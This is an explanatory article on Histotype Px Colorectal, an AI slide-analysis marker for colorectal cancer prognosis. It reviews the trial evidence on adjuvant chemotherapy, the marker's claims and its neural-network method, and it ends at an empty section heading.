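# Histotype Px Colorectal: an AI marker for deciding on chemotherapy after colorectal cancer surgery

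## What was reported in November 2026, and what is this marker?

Histotype Px Colorectal is a computer program that uses a picture of a bowel tumour to estimate how likely the patient is to die of the cancer. The Norwegian company DoMore Diagnostics develops and markets it to help decide whether a patient should have chemotherapy after surgery to remove the tumour.

Colorectal cancer starts in the colon or the rectum, which make up most of the large bowel. Each year about 2 million people develop it and 0.9 million die of it, according to *Precision biomarker based on digital pathology and artificial intelligence*, the first-year report of the EU project that supports the program, published on CORDIS, the EU's database of the research it funds. The program is for the approximately one million people a year who have surgery for stage II or stage III disease.

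Stage II cancer has grown into or through the outer bowel wall but has not reached the lymph nodes, the small glands that filter fluid draining from tissue. Stage III cancer has reached nearby lymph nodes but no distant organs, and stage IV cancer has spread to a distant organ. After surgery, a pathologist examines the removed tissue and gives two grades that determine the stage. The pT grade runs from 1 to 4 and describes how deep the tumour has grown; a pT4 tumour has grown through the outer surface of the bowel or into a neighbouring organ. The pN grade describes the lymph nodes. pN0 means the pathologist found no cancer in them, pN1 usually means cancer in one to three, and pN2 means cancer in four or more. A pT3 tumour with pN0 is therefore stage II, and the same tumour with two affected nodes is stage III. The number of nodes examined also matters, because a pathologist who had only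 a few to examine may have missed an affected one.

Adjuvant chemotherapy is given after surgery to kill cancer cells that may remain in the body, too few to show up on a scan. It usually lasts three to six months, and only some patients benefit. Marie-Christine Bakker, a physician and researcher at the University Medical Center Utrecht, told a European oncology congress in 2025 that of ten patients with stage III or high-risk stage II colon cancer who have the treatment, two benefit, three relapse anyway, and surgery had already cured the other five, according to the Dutch news site oncologie.nu. Doctors cannot tell beforehand which group a patient belongs to.

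The program uses the ordinary stained slide, so the patient gives no extra sample. After the operation, the laboratory preserves a piece of the tumour in formalin, embeds it in wax and cuts a section a few thousandths of a millimetre thick. A technician stains the section with haematoxylin and eosin, which colour the cell nuclei blue-purple and most of the rest pink. Pathologists have used these dyes since the nineteenth century. A scanner then turns the complete section into a high-resolution picture, called a whole-slide image, which the program analyses.

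### The report of 3 November 2026

The digital health trade publication ICT&health covered the program in *AI biomarker could improve colorectal cancer treatment* (2026). It reported that the program, made by DoMore Diagnostics, analyses digital images of tumour tissue to separate patients at relatively low risk of recurrence from those who may benefit from additional chemotherapy. According to the developers, results are ready within minutes on equipment that digital pathology laboratories already have. The company estimates that better selection could spare up to 250,000 patients worldwide each year from unnecessary treatment.

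This was a progress report on a commercial project with funding from the European Innovation Council, an EU body that gives young companies grants and investment. Neither a new trial nor an EU announcement seems to have prompted it. ICT&health referred only generally to "clinical validation studies", and the 250,000 figure had appeared months earlier in the project's description on CORDIS. The publication list there consists mostly of conference abstracts from 2024 and 2025 on American, Japanese and Dutch patients, together with two manuscripts submitted to journals. Euronews had run much the same story eleven months earlier, *This AI tool could spare cancer patients from chemotherapy they don't need* (Min, 2025), which included an interview with the company's chief executive, Torbjørn Furuseth. Judging the November claims therefore means going back to the earlier studies, the oldest of which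 dates from 2020.

### From research project to company

The marker came out of DoMore!, a project that the Institute for Cancer Genetics and Informatics at Oslo University Hospital led from 2016 to 2021. The Research Council of Norway chose it as one of three "Lighthouse" projects and gave it 60 million kroner. The project set out to address an old problem in pathology, which is that two pathologists often grade the same tumour differently, and the same pathologist may grade it differently on another day. According to the institute's final report, *The DoMore! Project* (2022), the researchers wanted objective digital markers for prostate, colorectal and lung cancer. They spent roughly a third of the budget on producing data, because few hospitals had scanned their slides. In total, they included 12,370 patients and scanned 81,173 stained sections.

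Researchers at the University of Oxford and University College London took part, and the first large study has authors from all three institutions. For that study, *Deep learning for prediction of colorectal cancer outcome*, Skrede, De Raedt and colleagues (2020) trained the software on slides from patients whose outcomes were already known. Andreas Kleppe, a research director at the Oslo hospital, told Min that the researchers feed in the images and the patients' outcomes several years after surgery, and the computer finds the relationship between them. This process does not directly use a pathologist's assessment of the tumour.

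The institute set up DoMore Diagnostics in 2020 to bring the results to market. Investors put in 15 million kroner, and the company took licences for four products, the first being the colorectal marker.

The hospital and the company remain closely linked. In the 2020 study, five authors declared a patent application on the method, and CORDIS now lists DoMore Diagnostics as the applicant for two patents on histological image analysis. For two validation papers within the EU project, outside hospitals (Stavanger and Utrecht) gather the patient data and lead the writing, while the company runs the slides through its software and helps with planning and interpretation. This arrangement is common for a commercial test, but it means that fully independent evaluations are rarer than the number of participating hospitals suggests.

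### Three names, two things

Reports on this technology use three names, often as if they were interchangeable.

DoMore-v1 is the slide-reading marker alone. Research papers usually call it DoMore-v1-CRC (for colorectal cancer). Its only input is the whole-slide image, and it classifies prognosis as good, uncertain or poor. Its commercial name is Histotype Px Colorectal, and the Oslo institute earlier called it "Histotyping".

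CAPAI (Combined Analysis of Pathologists and Artificial Intelligence) combines the DoMore-v1 result with pT, pN and the number of lymph nodes examined to classify risk as low, intermediate or high. Oslo University Hospital's *Accelerating implementation of AI-based methods in clinical practice* describes "DoMore v1/Histotype Px Colorectal" as one component of CAPAI. Older publications call the same combination a "clinical decision support system", without the acronym.

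The class names are the quickest way to tell which of the two a text is about, though some accounts mix them up. Linden (2024), in *Personalised medicine to relieve the health service*, an article for the industry network Oslo Cancer Cluster, wrote that the company's tool divides patients into low, intermediate and high risk based on their digital histology data. Those are CAPAI's classes, but CAPAI also requires the pathologist's grades. The confusion may come from the software, since the early version reported the probability of a poor outcome both with and without pT and pN.

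The mix-up matters because it involves a hazard ratio, which is the rate of an event in one group divided by the rate in another. A ratio of 1 means no difference. In the main studies of this marker, the event is death from colorectal cancer. With a hazard ratio of 4, patients in the worse group who are still alive die of the cancer at four times the rate of those in the better group. A hazard ratio is of little use to a patient without survival figures, because the number of deaths it implies depends on how many patients die in the better group. If 3 in 100 patients in the better group die of the cancer within three years, a ratio of 4 implies 11 or 12 deaths in 100 in the worse group. If 20 in 100 die in the better group, about 59 in 100 die in the worse group.

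The survival figure usually reported with it is cancer-specific survival, the share of patients who have not died of the cancer by a given time. Deaths from other causes do not count, which is sensible for a disease of older people, many of whom die of something else. But deaths from the side effects of chemotherapy may not count either, which is a drawback when the question is whether to give it.

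For the slide marker alone, Skrede and colleagues found a hazard ratio of 3.84 between poor and good prognosis. The figure of 10.7, between high and low risk, comes from combining the marker with the pathologist's pT and pN staging. The Research Council of Norway's project database correctly gives this ratio for the product "when combined with pathological staging parameters". The EU project's first-year report on CORDIS attributes a hazard ratio above 10 to Histotype Px without mentioning the pathologist's contribution. The 2026 review *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology* gives 10.71 as the ratio between "AI-predicted risk classes" in a passage on the DoMore-v1-CRC marker. Taken at face value, the last two descriptions credit the image analysis with prognostic information that comes from pT and pN, which every pathology department already has.

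### Prognostic and predictive markers

A second confusion goes deeper, because it concerns what kind of question the marker can answer at all.

A prognostic marker indicates how a patient is likely to fare. Age is one in pneumonia, because an 85-year-old is more likely to die of it than a 30-year-old, but a patient's age does not show whether an antibiotic will work. A predictive marker indicates which patients will benefit more from a treatment. A throat swab for streptococcal bacteria is one example, because penicillin can help a patient who has the bacteria but not one whose sore throat comes from a virus. Oncologists routinely use predictive markers in advanced bowel cancer. Skrede and colleagues give the example of drugs called epidermal growth factor receptor inhibitors, for which doctors select patients whose KRAS gene has no mutations.

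The November headline said only that the marker "could improve" treatment. The first sentence beneath it made a stronger, predictive claim, that the marker could help determine which patients "are likely to benefit from chemotherapy". The next sentence described a prognostic marker, one that "predicts the risk of cancer recurrence". The company also mixes the two kinds of claim. An announcement in Scientist Live presented the algorithm as identifying patients "who may or may not benefit", then cited data on how well it predicts survival. Furuseth, writing for oncologists in *Personalising cancer treatment with AI and digital pathology*, was more careful and described prognosis and sorting patients by risk. The 2020 study calls the marker prognostic throughout.

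There is a reasonable argument that a purely prognostic marker is enough to find the patients with little to gain from chemotherapy. It rests on absolute benefit, the percentage points by which a treatment lowers a patient's risk. Skrede and colleagues point out that adjuvant chemotherapy has cut recurrence and death from the cancer by about the same proportion, roughly 20%, in most well-designed trials. A patient with a 40% risk would then gain 8 percentage points and a patient with a 5% risk only 1, for the same months of side effects.

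The weak point is the assumption that the 20% holds within each of the marker's classes. A tumour that looks harmless on the slide might respond to chemotherapy better than average, or hardly at all, and data on risk cannot rule out either. To find out, researchers have to compare patients who had chemotherapy with similar patients in the same class who did not. The EU project's first-year report on CORDIS, which covers the period up to May 2025, says further studies are required "to fully validate the prognostic and predictive value" of the test. It also cites the marker's strong performance in both treated and untreated patients as a sign of potential predictive value. That performance does not by itself support the inference, because a purely prognostic marker would also be expected to separate high from low risk equally well with and without treatment.

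## Why is it hard to decide who should have chemotherapy after surgery?

The number of patients who benefit from chemotherapy after surgery depends on the stage of the cancer and the drugs used. The figures come mainly from QUASAR, a trial that compared chemotherapy with no chemotherapy; MOSAIC, a trial that tested adding a second drug; and IDEA, an analysis of six trials that compared three months of treatment with six months.

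### Chemotherapy against observation

Between 1994 and 2003, doctors in 19 countries enrolled 3,239 patients in the QUASAR trial. They chose patients for whom they were unsure chemotherapy was worthwhile, and 91% of these patients had stage II cancer. About seven in ten had colon cancer and the rest had rectal cancer. The investigators randomly assigned half to chemotherapy and half to observation, with chemotherapy reserved for patients whose cancer returned. The main drug was fluorouracil, which stops dividing cells from making DNA. Patients received it with folinic acid, which strengthens its effect.

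After a median follow-up of five and a half years, 311 patients had died in the chemotherapy group and 370 in the observation group. Gray, Barnwell and colleagues (2007), in *Adjuvant chemotherapy versus observation in patients with colorectal cancer*, calculated that chemotherapy lowered the risk of death from any cause by 18% and the risk of recurrence by 22%. The absolute gain is small. If 20 in 100 patients would die within five years without chemotherapy, an 18% reduction saves 3.6 of them, so doctors have to treat about 28 patients to save one. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, is 1 to 6 lives saved per 100.

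Nearly all the difference in recurrence arose in the first two years, when the cancer returned in 9.2% of the chemotherapy group and 14.0% of the observation group. After that, the two groups relapsed at about the same rate. This suggests that chemotherapy prevented some recurrences, because if it had only delayed them, the chemotherapy group would have relapsed at a higher rate in later years.

Older patients may benefit less from chemotherapy. Among patients aged 70 and over, 95 of 331 died with chemotherapy and 93 of 332 without it. The lack of benefit could be due to chance, as Gray and colleagues acknowledged, and other studies have found a benefit at that age. But even if the 3.6-point gain is the same for older patients, it adds fewer years to their lives. Gray and colleagues estimated that chemotherapy would add about a year to the life expectancy of a 55-year-old and four months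 to that of a 75-year-old, or ten months and two months after deducting two months for poorer quality of life during treatment. Nearly 70% of people with colon cancer are over 65, according to *Localised Colon Cancer*, the European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) guideline by Argiles, Tabernero and colleagues (2020).

QUASAR is easy to confuse with QUASAR 2, a later trial whose patients Skrede and colleagues used to validate the marker.

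### Adding oxaliplatin, and for how long

Doctors had been giving chemotherapy for stage III colon cancer since the early 1990s, so later trials mostly compared one treatment with another. In MOSAIC, 2,246 patients with stage II or III colon cancer had six months of fluorouracil and folinic acid, and half of them, chosen at random, also had oxaliplatin, a platinum drug that damages DNA. After five years, 73.3% of patients given oxaliplatin were alive and free of disease, compared with 67.4% of those who didn't have it, according to *Improved overall survival with oxaliplatin, fluorouracil, and leucovorin as adjuvant treatment* (2009).

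The ten-year results differed sharply by stage. *Adjuvant Fluorouracil, Leucovorin, and Oxaliplatin in Stage II to III Colon Cancer* (2015) reported that 67.1% of stage III patients on oxaliplatin were alive, against 59.0% without it, a gain of 8.1 percentage points. In stage II there was no gain, with 78.4% alive on oxaliplatin and 79.5% without it. According to The ASCO Post's *10-Year Results of MOSAIC Trial Show Continued Survival Benefit of Adjuvant FOLFOX4*, stage II patients with high-risk features seemed to do a little better on oxaliplatin, with survival of 75.4% against 71.7%, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

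Oxaliplatin also damages nerves, and the damage builds up with each dose. The IDEA collaboration therefore asked whether patients could stop after three months. It pooled six randomised trials from 12 countries, with 12,835 stage III colon cancer patients who all had oxaliplatin. Their doctors chose whether to combine it with fluorouracil and folinic acid, given through a drip (FOLFOX), or with capecitabine, a tablet that the body converts into fluorouracil (CAPOX).

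*Effect of duration of adjuvant chemotherapy for patients with stage III colon* (André, Meyerhardt and colleagues, 2020) reported that 82.4% of patients assigned to three months of chemotherapy were alive after five years, compared with 82.8% of those assigned to six months. The investigators had decided beforehand to accept a hazard ratio for death of up to 1.11, which would mean losing half the benefit oxaliplatin had added in MOSAIC. The estimate was 1.02, but its confidence interval reached 1.11, and after correction for multiple comparisons the result missed the threshold, so the trials formally failed.

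Whether three months of chemotherapy was enough seemed to depend on the drug given with oxaliplatin. Patients on CAPOX did as well with three months as with six. With FOLFOX, six months gave better disease-free survival, though overall survival was only 1.2 percentage points higher (83.8% against 82.6%). André and colleagues concluded that three months of CAPOX should be standard for most stage III patients. The trials did not randomise patients between CAPOX and FOLFOX, so they cannot show whether three months of CAPOX is as good as six months of FOLFOX.

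### The price in side effects

In a QUASAR substudy of fluorouracil and folinic acid, 31% of patients who had five-day courses every four weeks suffered a severe or life-threatening side effect (grade 3 or 4), compared with 10% of those treated weekly. The main side effects included diarrhoea, mouth sores and a shortage of white blood cells. Quality of life fell during treatment and then recovered. In the wider QUASAR programme, Gray and colleagues counted five deaths from side effects among almost 6,000 patients who had chemotherapy, fewer than one in a thousand.

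Oxaliplatin has harsher side effects. In the IDEA trials, 57% of patients on six months of FOLFOX had at least one grade 3 or 4 side effect, compared with 38% of those on three months. With CAPOX, the figures were 37% and 24%. Nineteen patients died of side effects, about two in a thousand of those with safety data.

The nerve damage typically causes numbness, tingling or pain in the hands and feet, and it can last for years. In IDEA, 44.5% of patients assigned to six months of treatment had nerve symptoms of grade 2 or worse during treatment or in the month after it, compared with 16.0% of those assigned to three months. The symptoms ease for many patients. In MOSAIC, 1.3% still had grade 3 neuropathy twelve months after treatment, and 0.7% had it after four years. The MOSAIC figures exclude milder numbness, which can still make it hard to fasten buttons or use a keyboard.

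DoMore Diagnostics is more pessimistic. According to its project report on CORDIS, up to 50% of patients are admitted to hospital with serious side effects, up to 1% die and 30% have lasting health problems. The last figure is plausible if it includes mild nerve symptoms. The death rate is several times that recorded in QUASAR and IDEA, but trials enrol fitter patients than ordinary clinics see, so the true rate in routine care may well lie in between. The 50% figure is hard to reconcile with the trials. A grade 3 or 4 side effect is often an abnormal blood count that doesn't require a hospital stay, and the two groups in QUASAR used about the same amount of health care apart from the chemotherapy itself, although that trial used the milder drugs.

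### How guidelines draw the line

For stage II cancer, European and American guidelines start from the pathologist's report and look for signs that the cancer is more likely to return. The European guideline sorts these signs into major and minor. The American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) guideline, *Adjuvant Therapy for Stage II Colon Cancer* (2021), advises against routine chemotherapy for patients with none of these signs. It recommends that doctors offer chemotherapy to some patients and allows them to offer it to others.

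| Feature of a stage II tumour | Europe: Argiles and colleagues | US: *Adjuvant Therapy for Stage II Colon Cancer* |
|---|---|---|
| T4 (the deepest growth) | Major | Should offer |
| Fewer than 12 lymph nodes examined | Major | May offer |
| Perforated bowel | Major | May offer |
| Blocked bowel | Minor | May offer |
| Cancer in blood vessels, lymph vessels or along nerves | Minor | May offer |
| Cells that look very abnormal (high grade) | Minor | May offer |
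| High level of the tumour protein CEA in the blood before surgery | Minor | Not listed |
| Many small clusters of cells breaking away at the tumour's edge (budding) | Not listed | May offer |

The two lists largely agree, but "may offer" leaves much of the decision to the doctor and patient. ASCO does not routinely recommend oxaliplatin for stage II either, though it allows the drug after discussion with the patient.

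These features also separate patients less well than one might expect. From preliminary QUASAR data, Gray and colleagues put the five-year risk of death without chemotherapy at about 30% for stage II patients with high-risk features and 20% for those without. If chemotherapy reduced that risk by the same 18% in both groups, it would save 5.4 lives per 100 in the first and 3.6 in the second. A patient who would accept treatment for the larger gain might well accept it for the smaller. The researchers could not check whether the drugs work equally well in both groups, because they had pathology data for only a fifth of the patients. They inferred that they do from the similar proportional reduction in stages II and III. They added that a reliable predictor of sensitivity to chemotherapy would be more useful than further risk factors.

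In stage III the usual question is how much chemotherapy to give. Guidelines use tumour and node stage, which every pathology report contains, to divide patients into a low-risk group, with T1 to T3 tumours and N1 nodes, and a high-risk group, with T4 tumours, N2 nodes or both. In IDEA, 59% of patients were in the low-risk group. Five-year survival was 89.3% in the low-risk group and 73.1% in the high-risk group.

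It is less certain whether the division also shows which patients need six months of chemotherapy. High-risk patients had better disease-free survival with six months, and low-risk patients had little to gain from the extra three. But a test for interaction, which checks whether the effect of treatment length differs between the groups, was not significant. ESMO's *eUpdate Early Colon Cancer Treatment Recommendations* advises caution for this reason, and because the trial protocol had not specified the combined risk groups in advance. As with the Norwegian marker, the stage III groups are well established as prognostic, but the evidence that they predict treatment benefit is weak.

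### Mismatch repair and the ATOMIC trial

The choice of drugs can depend on a laboratory test of mismatch repair, the system cells use to correct copying errors in their DNA. When this system fails, mutations build up, especially in short repeated stretches of DNA called microsatellites. Pathologists can detect the defect by staining the tumour for the repair proteins or by testing the microsatellites. The defect occurs in roughly 20% of stage II and 12% of stage III cancers, according to the *Report from the 27th Annual Western Canadian Gastrointestinal Cancer Consensus Conference*.

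Patients with mismatch-repair-deficient tumours tend to do better than others at the same stage. In stage II, fluorouracil or capecitabine alone seems to help them little, and in some studies it may have done harm. ASCO therefore advises against routine chemotherapy for them too. If high-risk features favour treatment, it recommends a combination with oxaliplatin. MOSAIC gives this some support. Among patients with these tumours, the death rate with oxaliplatin was less than half that without it, but there were only 95 such patients, and the confidence interval was wide enough to include no benefit.

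The many mutations also produce abnormal proteins that the immune system can recognise and attack. Tumours can hold off this attack with a protein called PD-L1, which the drug atezolizumab blocks. In the ATOMIC trial, researchers in the US and Germany gave 712 patients with mismatch-repair-deficient stage III colon cancer six months of FOLFOX, and gave a randomly chosen half atezolizumab for a year as well. *Atezolizumab plus FOLFOX for Stage III Mismatch Repair-Deficient Colon Cancer* (Sinicrope, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reported that 86.3% of the atezolizumab group were alive and free of disease after three years, compared with 76.2% of those on chemotherapy alone. Adding atezolizumab halved the rate of recurrence or death, a much larger effect than oxaliplatin had in MOSAIC.

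Patients given atezolizumab have not lived longer so far. The ASCO Post's *Adjuvant Atezolizumab and mFOLFOX6 in Stage III Mismatch Repair–Deficient Colon Cancer* reports 31 deaths with atezolizumab and 33 without, too few to settle whether the drug extends survival. Grade 3 or 4 side effects occurred in 84.1% of patients with atezolizumab and 71.9% without, and the investigators attributed two deaths in the atezolizumab group to treatment.

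It is also unclear how much chemotherapy these patients need alongside the immunotherapy. The researchers designed ATOMIC before the IDEA results came out, and all its patients were due to have six months of FOLFOX, which many would not get today. ESMO Daily Reporter's *Treatment duration of immunotherapy combination does not impact on disease-free survival* (2026) described an analysis in which atezolizumab brought no clear benefit to patients who had received six or fewer of the twelve chemotherapy cycles. Guillem Argilés, an oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, warned against drawing strong conclusions from this. Those patients had stopped early because of side effects or other illness, so the number of cycles was not the only difference between them and the other patients.

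ATOMIC does not help the large majority of patients, whose tumours have working mismatch repair. Wan, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *Colorectal Cancer* that immunotherapy has shown limited benefit in such cancers. For these patients, the decision about chemotherapy still rests mainly on stage and risk features.

### Do 90% of treated patients gain nothing?

DoMore Diagnostics argues that most chemotherapy after bowel cancer surgery is wasted. *This AI tool could spare cancer patients chemo that isn't needed*, a news summary from AllMind, reports the company's view that 96–98% of stage II patients and 80% of stage III patients have the side effects without any benefit. That would average 88 or 89% in a group with equal numbers from each stage. Linden says 15% benefit, which leaves 85% who do not.

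The stage III figure can be checked against the European guideline. After surgery alone, Argiles and colleagues put five-year survival at 45–65%. They estimate that fluorouracil or capecitabine lowers the risk of death by 10–15 percentage points, and that oxaliplatin takes off another 4–5. With the middle of each range, and five-year survival as a rough stand-in for cure, 100 stage III patients who all have the combination divide as follows:

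- 55 would have survived with surgery alone;
- 17 survive because of the chemotherapy;
- 28 relapse and die in spite of it.

By this count, 83 of the 100 gain nothing from chemotherapy, close to the company's 80%. The split also matches Bakker's five, two and three in ten. In IDEA, about 70% of patients were alive and free of disease after five years, weighted by the size of the two risk groups, which is close to the 72 survivors here. Overall survival in IDEA was higher, at nearly 83%, partly because doctors have become better at treating cancer that has come back.

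The number of patients saved is the least certain of the three. It adds together gains from different trials, and the surgery-alone figure is old because chemotherapy has been standard in stage III for about thirty years. Surgery may cure more patients now. Carmen Allegra, an adviser at the US National Cancer Institute, puts the share at about 60%, which would leave fewer for chemotherapy to save. If chemotherapy cut the risk of death by only the 20% that Skrede and colleagues cite, it would save 9 of the 45 patients in 100 who would otherwise die, and the other 91 would gain nothing. That 20% is closer to the effect of one drug, such as fluorouracil compared with no chemotherapy or oxaliplatin added to fluorouracil, than to the effect of both together.

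For stage II, the QUASAR estimate of 3.6 lives saved per 100 patients means that 96.4 gain nothing, which agrees with the company's range. But that estimate is for patients without high-risk features, for whom ASCO does not recommend routine chemotherapy. For patients with these features, the estimate is 5.4 lives saved, so 94.6 gain nothing. Stage III patients should make up a larger share of those who actually have chemotherapy. If three in four had stage III cancer, the company's own percentages would mean that about 84% gain nothing. So "up to 90%" is at the high end of what the trials support, while "more than 80%" is a fair description.

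Of every 100 patients with stage III disease, 83 gain nothing from chemotherapy, but only 55 of them could safely skip it, because surgery has already cured them. In the other 28, the cancer comes back despite chemotherapy. They need a better treatment, and stronger chemotherapy does not seem to be the answer. ESMO's *Too much too late in high-risk, stage III colon cancer?* reports that intensifying the drugs did not improve outcomes. A perfect test of risk would identify the 55, but it would put the 17 patients whom chemotherapy saves in the same high-risk group as the 28 whom it does not help.

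No test done before treatment can reliably distinguish these patients. Blood tests for tumour DNA detect some of the remaining cancer that scans miss, but a negative result does not rule out remaining cancer. Doctors also cannot tell in advance whether any remaining cells would survive the drugs.

Waiting does not fully solve the problem either. If a treated patient relapses, chemotherapy did not cure the cancer, though it may have delayed its return. A treated patient who is well after five years could be one of the 55 who would have been well without chemotherapy or one of the 17 who are well because of it. Both groups had the same treatment and have clear scans, and nobody can observe what would have happened to them without the drugs. On these figures, the chance that such a patient survived because of chemotherapy is 17 in 72, or a little under one in four.

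## How does the software turn a tissue slide into a risk class?

The Oslo researchers trained DoMore-v1 on whether each patient died of the cancer, an outcome they could observe in each patient, unlike the benefit of chemotherapy. The software outlines the tumour on the scan, cuts the outlined area into small squares and scores them. It then uses the scores to class the patient's prognosis as good, uncertain or poor. Skrede and colleagues describe each step in the appendix and protocol of their 2020 study. The process took a median of 2.8 minutes per patient on a computer with a gaming graphics card.

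### Outlining the tumour

At the highest magnification, which scanner manufacturers call 40x, a whole-slide image measures about 100,000 by 100,000 pixels. Each pixel covers about 0.24 micrometres, so the image shows an area about 2.4 centimetres across. This is far too many pixels for a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting its numerical settings until its output fits the known answers. Shrinking the image to a manageable 512 pixels across would not help, because each pixel would then be wider than a cell.

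The software starts by finding the cancer. A first network estimates the probability that each pixel in a reduced copy of the image shows tumour. It does this for eight versions of the copy, each turned or mirrored differently, and the software averages the results. The software then fits the tumour border to visible edges in the tissue, fills holes and discards small fragments.

This first network learned from tumour outlines that a pathologist had drawn or checked, which showed where the cancer was but not how dangerous it looked. A pathologist outlined the tumour by hand on 1,077 images, and the researchers trained an early version on them. They then ran that version on more images, a pathologist corrected the unsatisfactory outlines, and the researchers trained the final version on the checked outlines from 1,717 patients.

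The software then cuts the outlined area into a grid of square tiles, each 512 by 512 pixels, at two magnifications. A tile at 40x is about 0.12 millimetres wide and shows cell nuclei in detail, while one at 10x is about 0.49 millimetres wide and shows how the tumour's glands are arranged. The software keeps a tile only if its four corners and the midpoints of its sides lie inside the outline. An average scan in the training set yielded about 7,000 tiles at 40x and 380 at 10x. Because pixel size varies between scanner models, the software rescales all tiles to the same physical width, but scores still differ slightly between scanners.

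A few patients get no result. In QUASAR 2, the trial that supplied the validation patients, 1,132 patients had tumour on their slides. On the main scanner, 19 of them had no outline, and three more had one too small to hold a single 10x tile.

### Why the software judges tiles in groups

To train a network, researchers have to give it the right answer for each example. Here they knew what had happened to each patient, but not which part of the tumour was responsible. The simplest solution, labelling every tile with the patient's outcome, could give opposite labels to tiles that look the same, because a tumour that killed one patient may contain areas that look just like areas of a tumour that surgery cured in another. The network would then learn from many wrong answers.

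Multiple instance learning avoids this by labelling a collection of examples, called a bag, instead of each example, called an instance. For DoMore-v1, each training bag held 64 tiles drawn at random from one scan and was labelled with the patient's outcome. If a telling feature appears in 10% of a tumour's tiles, a single random tile has a 90% chance of lacking it, but the chance that all 64 tiles lack it is only about 1 in 850. The bag's label is therefore much more likely to match its contents than a single tile's label would be.

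The network also needs a rule for combining the instances. Traditionally, a bag counts as positive if at least one instance is positive. That works for deciding whether a lymph node contains cancer, for example, because one clump of cancer cells is enough. It works badly when most images contain a few misleading cells. *Classifying and Segmenting Microscopy Images Using Convolutional Multiple Instance Learning* (Kraus, Ba and Frey, 2015) describes this problem in images of yeast and breast cancer cells, where each image had one label for hundreds of cells. One task was to recognise which of 12 kinds of drug effect a breast cancer image showed. A network that relied on the highest-scoring spot in each image was right 45% of the time, compared with 94% for plain averaging and 96% for Noisy-AND, the paper's new rule. Most of the gain therefore came from using the whole image.

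Kraus and his co-workers also trained a network on single yeast cells, giving each cell the label of its image. On a scale from 0 to 1, the network scored 0.86 against these inherited labels but only 0.74 against labels that people had assigned cell by cell. It had learned some of the mistakes in its training labels. Networks trained on whole images with Noisy-AND scored higher against the hand-assigned labels than against the inherited ones, but their scores on the hand-assigned labels were between 0.74 and 0.76, hardly better than the first network's.

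The Oslo results also suggest that mislabelled tiles do less harm than one would expect, perhaps because many of the errors cancel out over thousands of tiles. Besides DoMore-v1, Skrede and colleagues trained a standard image network, Inception v3, by labelling every tile with the patient's outcome, and averaged its tile scores for each patient. They compared the two markers by the c-index, the share of patient pairs that a score ranks in the right order, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the validation trial, DoMore-v1 reached 0.674 and the simpler approach 0.654, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. The networks differed in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels.

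### From tiles to one score

A second network, MobileNetV2, turns each tile into numbers. It is a convolutional network, meaning it passes small filters over the image. The first layers detect simple patterns such as edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into more complex ones. Google researchers designed MobileNetV2 to be small enough for phones. Transformers, a newer type of network, have since become the state of the art for slide analysis, according to *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology*.

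A small network was useful because each training step involved 2,048 tiles, in 32 bags of 64. Even then, the researchers had to save memory, so they used all 64 tiles to calculate a bag's score but only eight to work out how to adjust MobileNetV2. For a new patient, the software uses every tile on the slide.

MobileNetV2 reduces each tile to just two numbers, one for good outcome and one for poor. Noisy-AND then pools the numbers from all the tiles, separately for each outcome. In the notation of Kraus and colleagues, slightly simplified, the formula is:

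P = (σ(a(m − b)) − σ(−ab)) / (σ(a(1 − b)) − σ(−ab))

Here m is the average tile score for one outcome, from 0 to 1, and P is the pooled score. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. P rises fastest when m is near b, a soft threshold that the network learns during training. The constant a, which the researchers fix in advance, sets how steeply P rises. The remaining terms make P exactly 0 when m is 0 and exactly 1 when m is 1.

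For example, if a = 10 and b = 0.5 (chosen for convenience, not the values in DoMore-v1), then σ(−ab) = σ(−5) ≈ 0.0067 and σ(a(1 − b)) = σ(5) ≈ 0.9933, so the formula's denominator is about 0.987.

- If the average tile score is 0.4, then σ(a(m − b)) is σ(−1), or 0.269. The pooled score is (0.269 − 0.007) / 0.987, or 0.27.
- If the average tile score is 0.6, then σ(a(m − b)) is σ(1), or 0.731. The pooled score is (0.731 − 0.007) / 0.987, or 0.73.

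The formula turns a difference of 0.2 between the averages into one of nearly 0.5, pushing tumours on either side of the threshold further apart. A few odd tiles have little effect because they barely change the average.

An older formula, Noisy-OR, gives the probability that at least one tile is positive, treating the tiles as independent. For a slide with 400 tiles that each score 0.01, it returns 98%, although no tile looks suspicious. Noisy-AND, with the values above, returns less than 0.1%. Kraus and colleagues tried Noisy-OR on their microscopy images and found it failed because it was too sensitive to outliers.

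*Classifying and segmenting microscopy images with deep multiple instance learning*, the journal version of the work, explains that the name comes from the logical AND. It also reports a test of the idea on pictures that each contained 100 handwritten digits. A picture labelled "four", for example, contained 40 fours and 60 zeros, and a picture labelled "five" contained 50 fives and 50 zeros. The network was given only the label of each picture, not the positions of the digits, and learned to pick out the relevant ones.

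Averaging across tiles suits features that run through much of the tumour better than a small but dangerous patch. If very aggressive-looking cells fill 5% of the tiles, they can raise the average by at most 0.05. A single slide also shows only a thin slice of the tumour, and Skrede and colleagues suggest that analysing several samples from each tumour might improve accuracy.

A last, simple network takes the two pooled numbers and produces a score between 0 and 1 for poor outcome.

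### Ten networks and three classes

The researchers trained five networks at each magnification, ten in all. Training is partly random, for example in the initial settings and the choice of tiles, so networks trained on the same patients give somewhat different scores. The software averages the five scores at each magnification, which evens out some of the differences.

The software then compares the average at each magnification with a threshold. An average counts as poor if it is above 0.51 at 10x or above 0.56 at 40x. The patient's class is poor prognosis if both averages are poor, good prognosis if neither is, and uncertain if only one is. A patient with 0.60 at 10x and 0.50 at 40x would be classed as uncertain.

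The name "uncertain" is slightly misleading, because some borderline cases fall into the other classes. The software gives a good prognosis to a patient with averages of 0.50 and 0.55, but a poor prognosis to one with 0.52 and 0.57. The researchers also defined a continuous score, the mean of the two averages, which would show a doctor how close a patient is to the border.

A score of 0.6 means that the slide looks more like those of patients who died early than those of long-term survivors. None of these scores is a patient's risk of dying, because the networks were trained on a different mix of outcomes from that found in real patients. The researchers repeated examples of the rarer outcome until the networks received equal numbers of good and poor ones, and they left out patients whose outcome fell in between. Only follow-up of other patients can show how many people with a given score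 die.

### The patients behind the training

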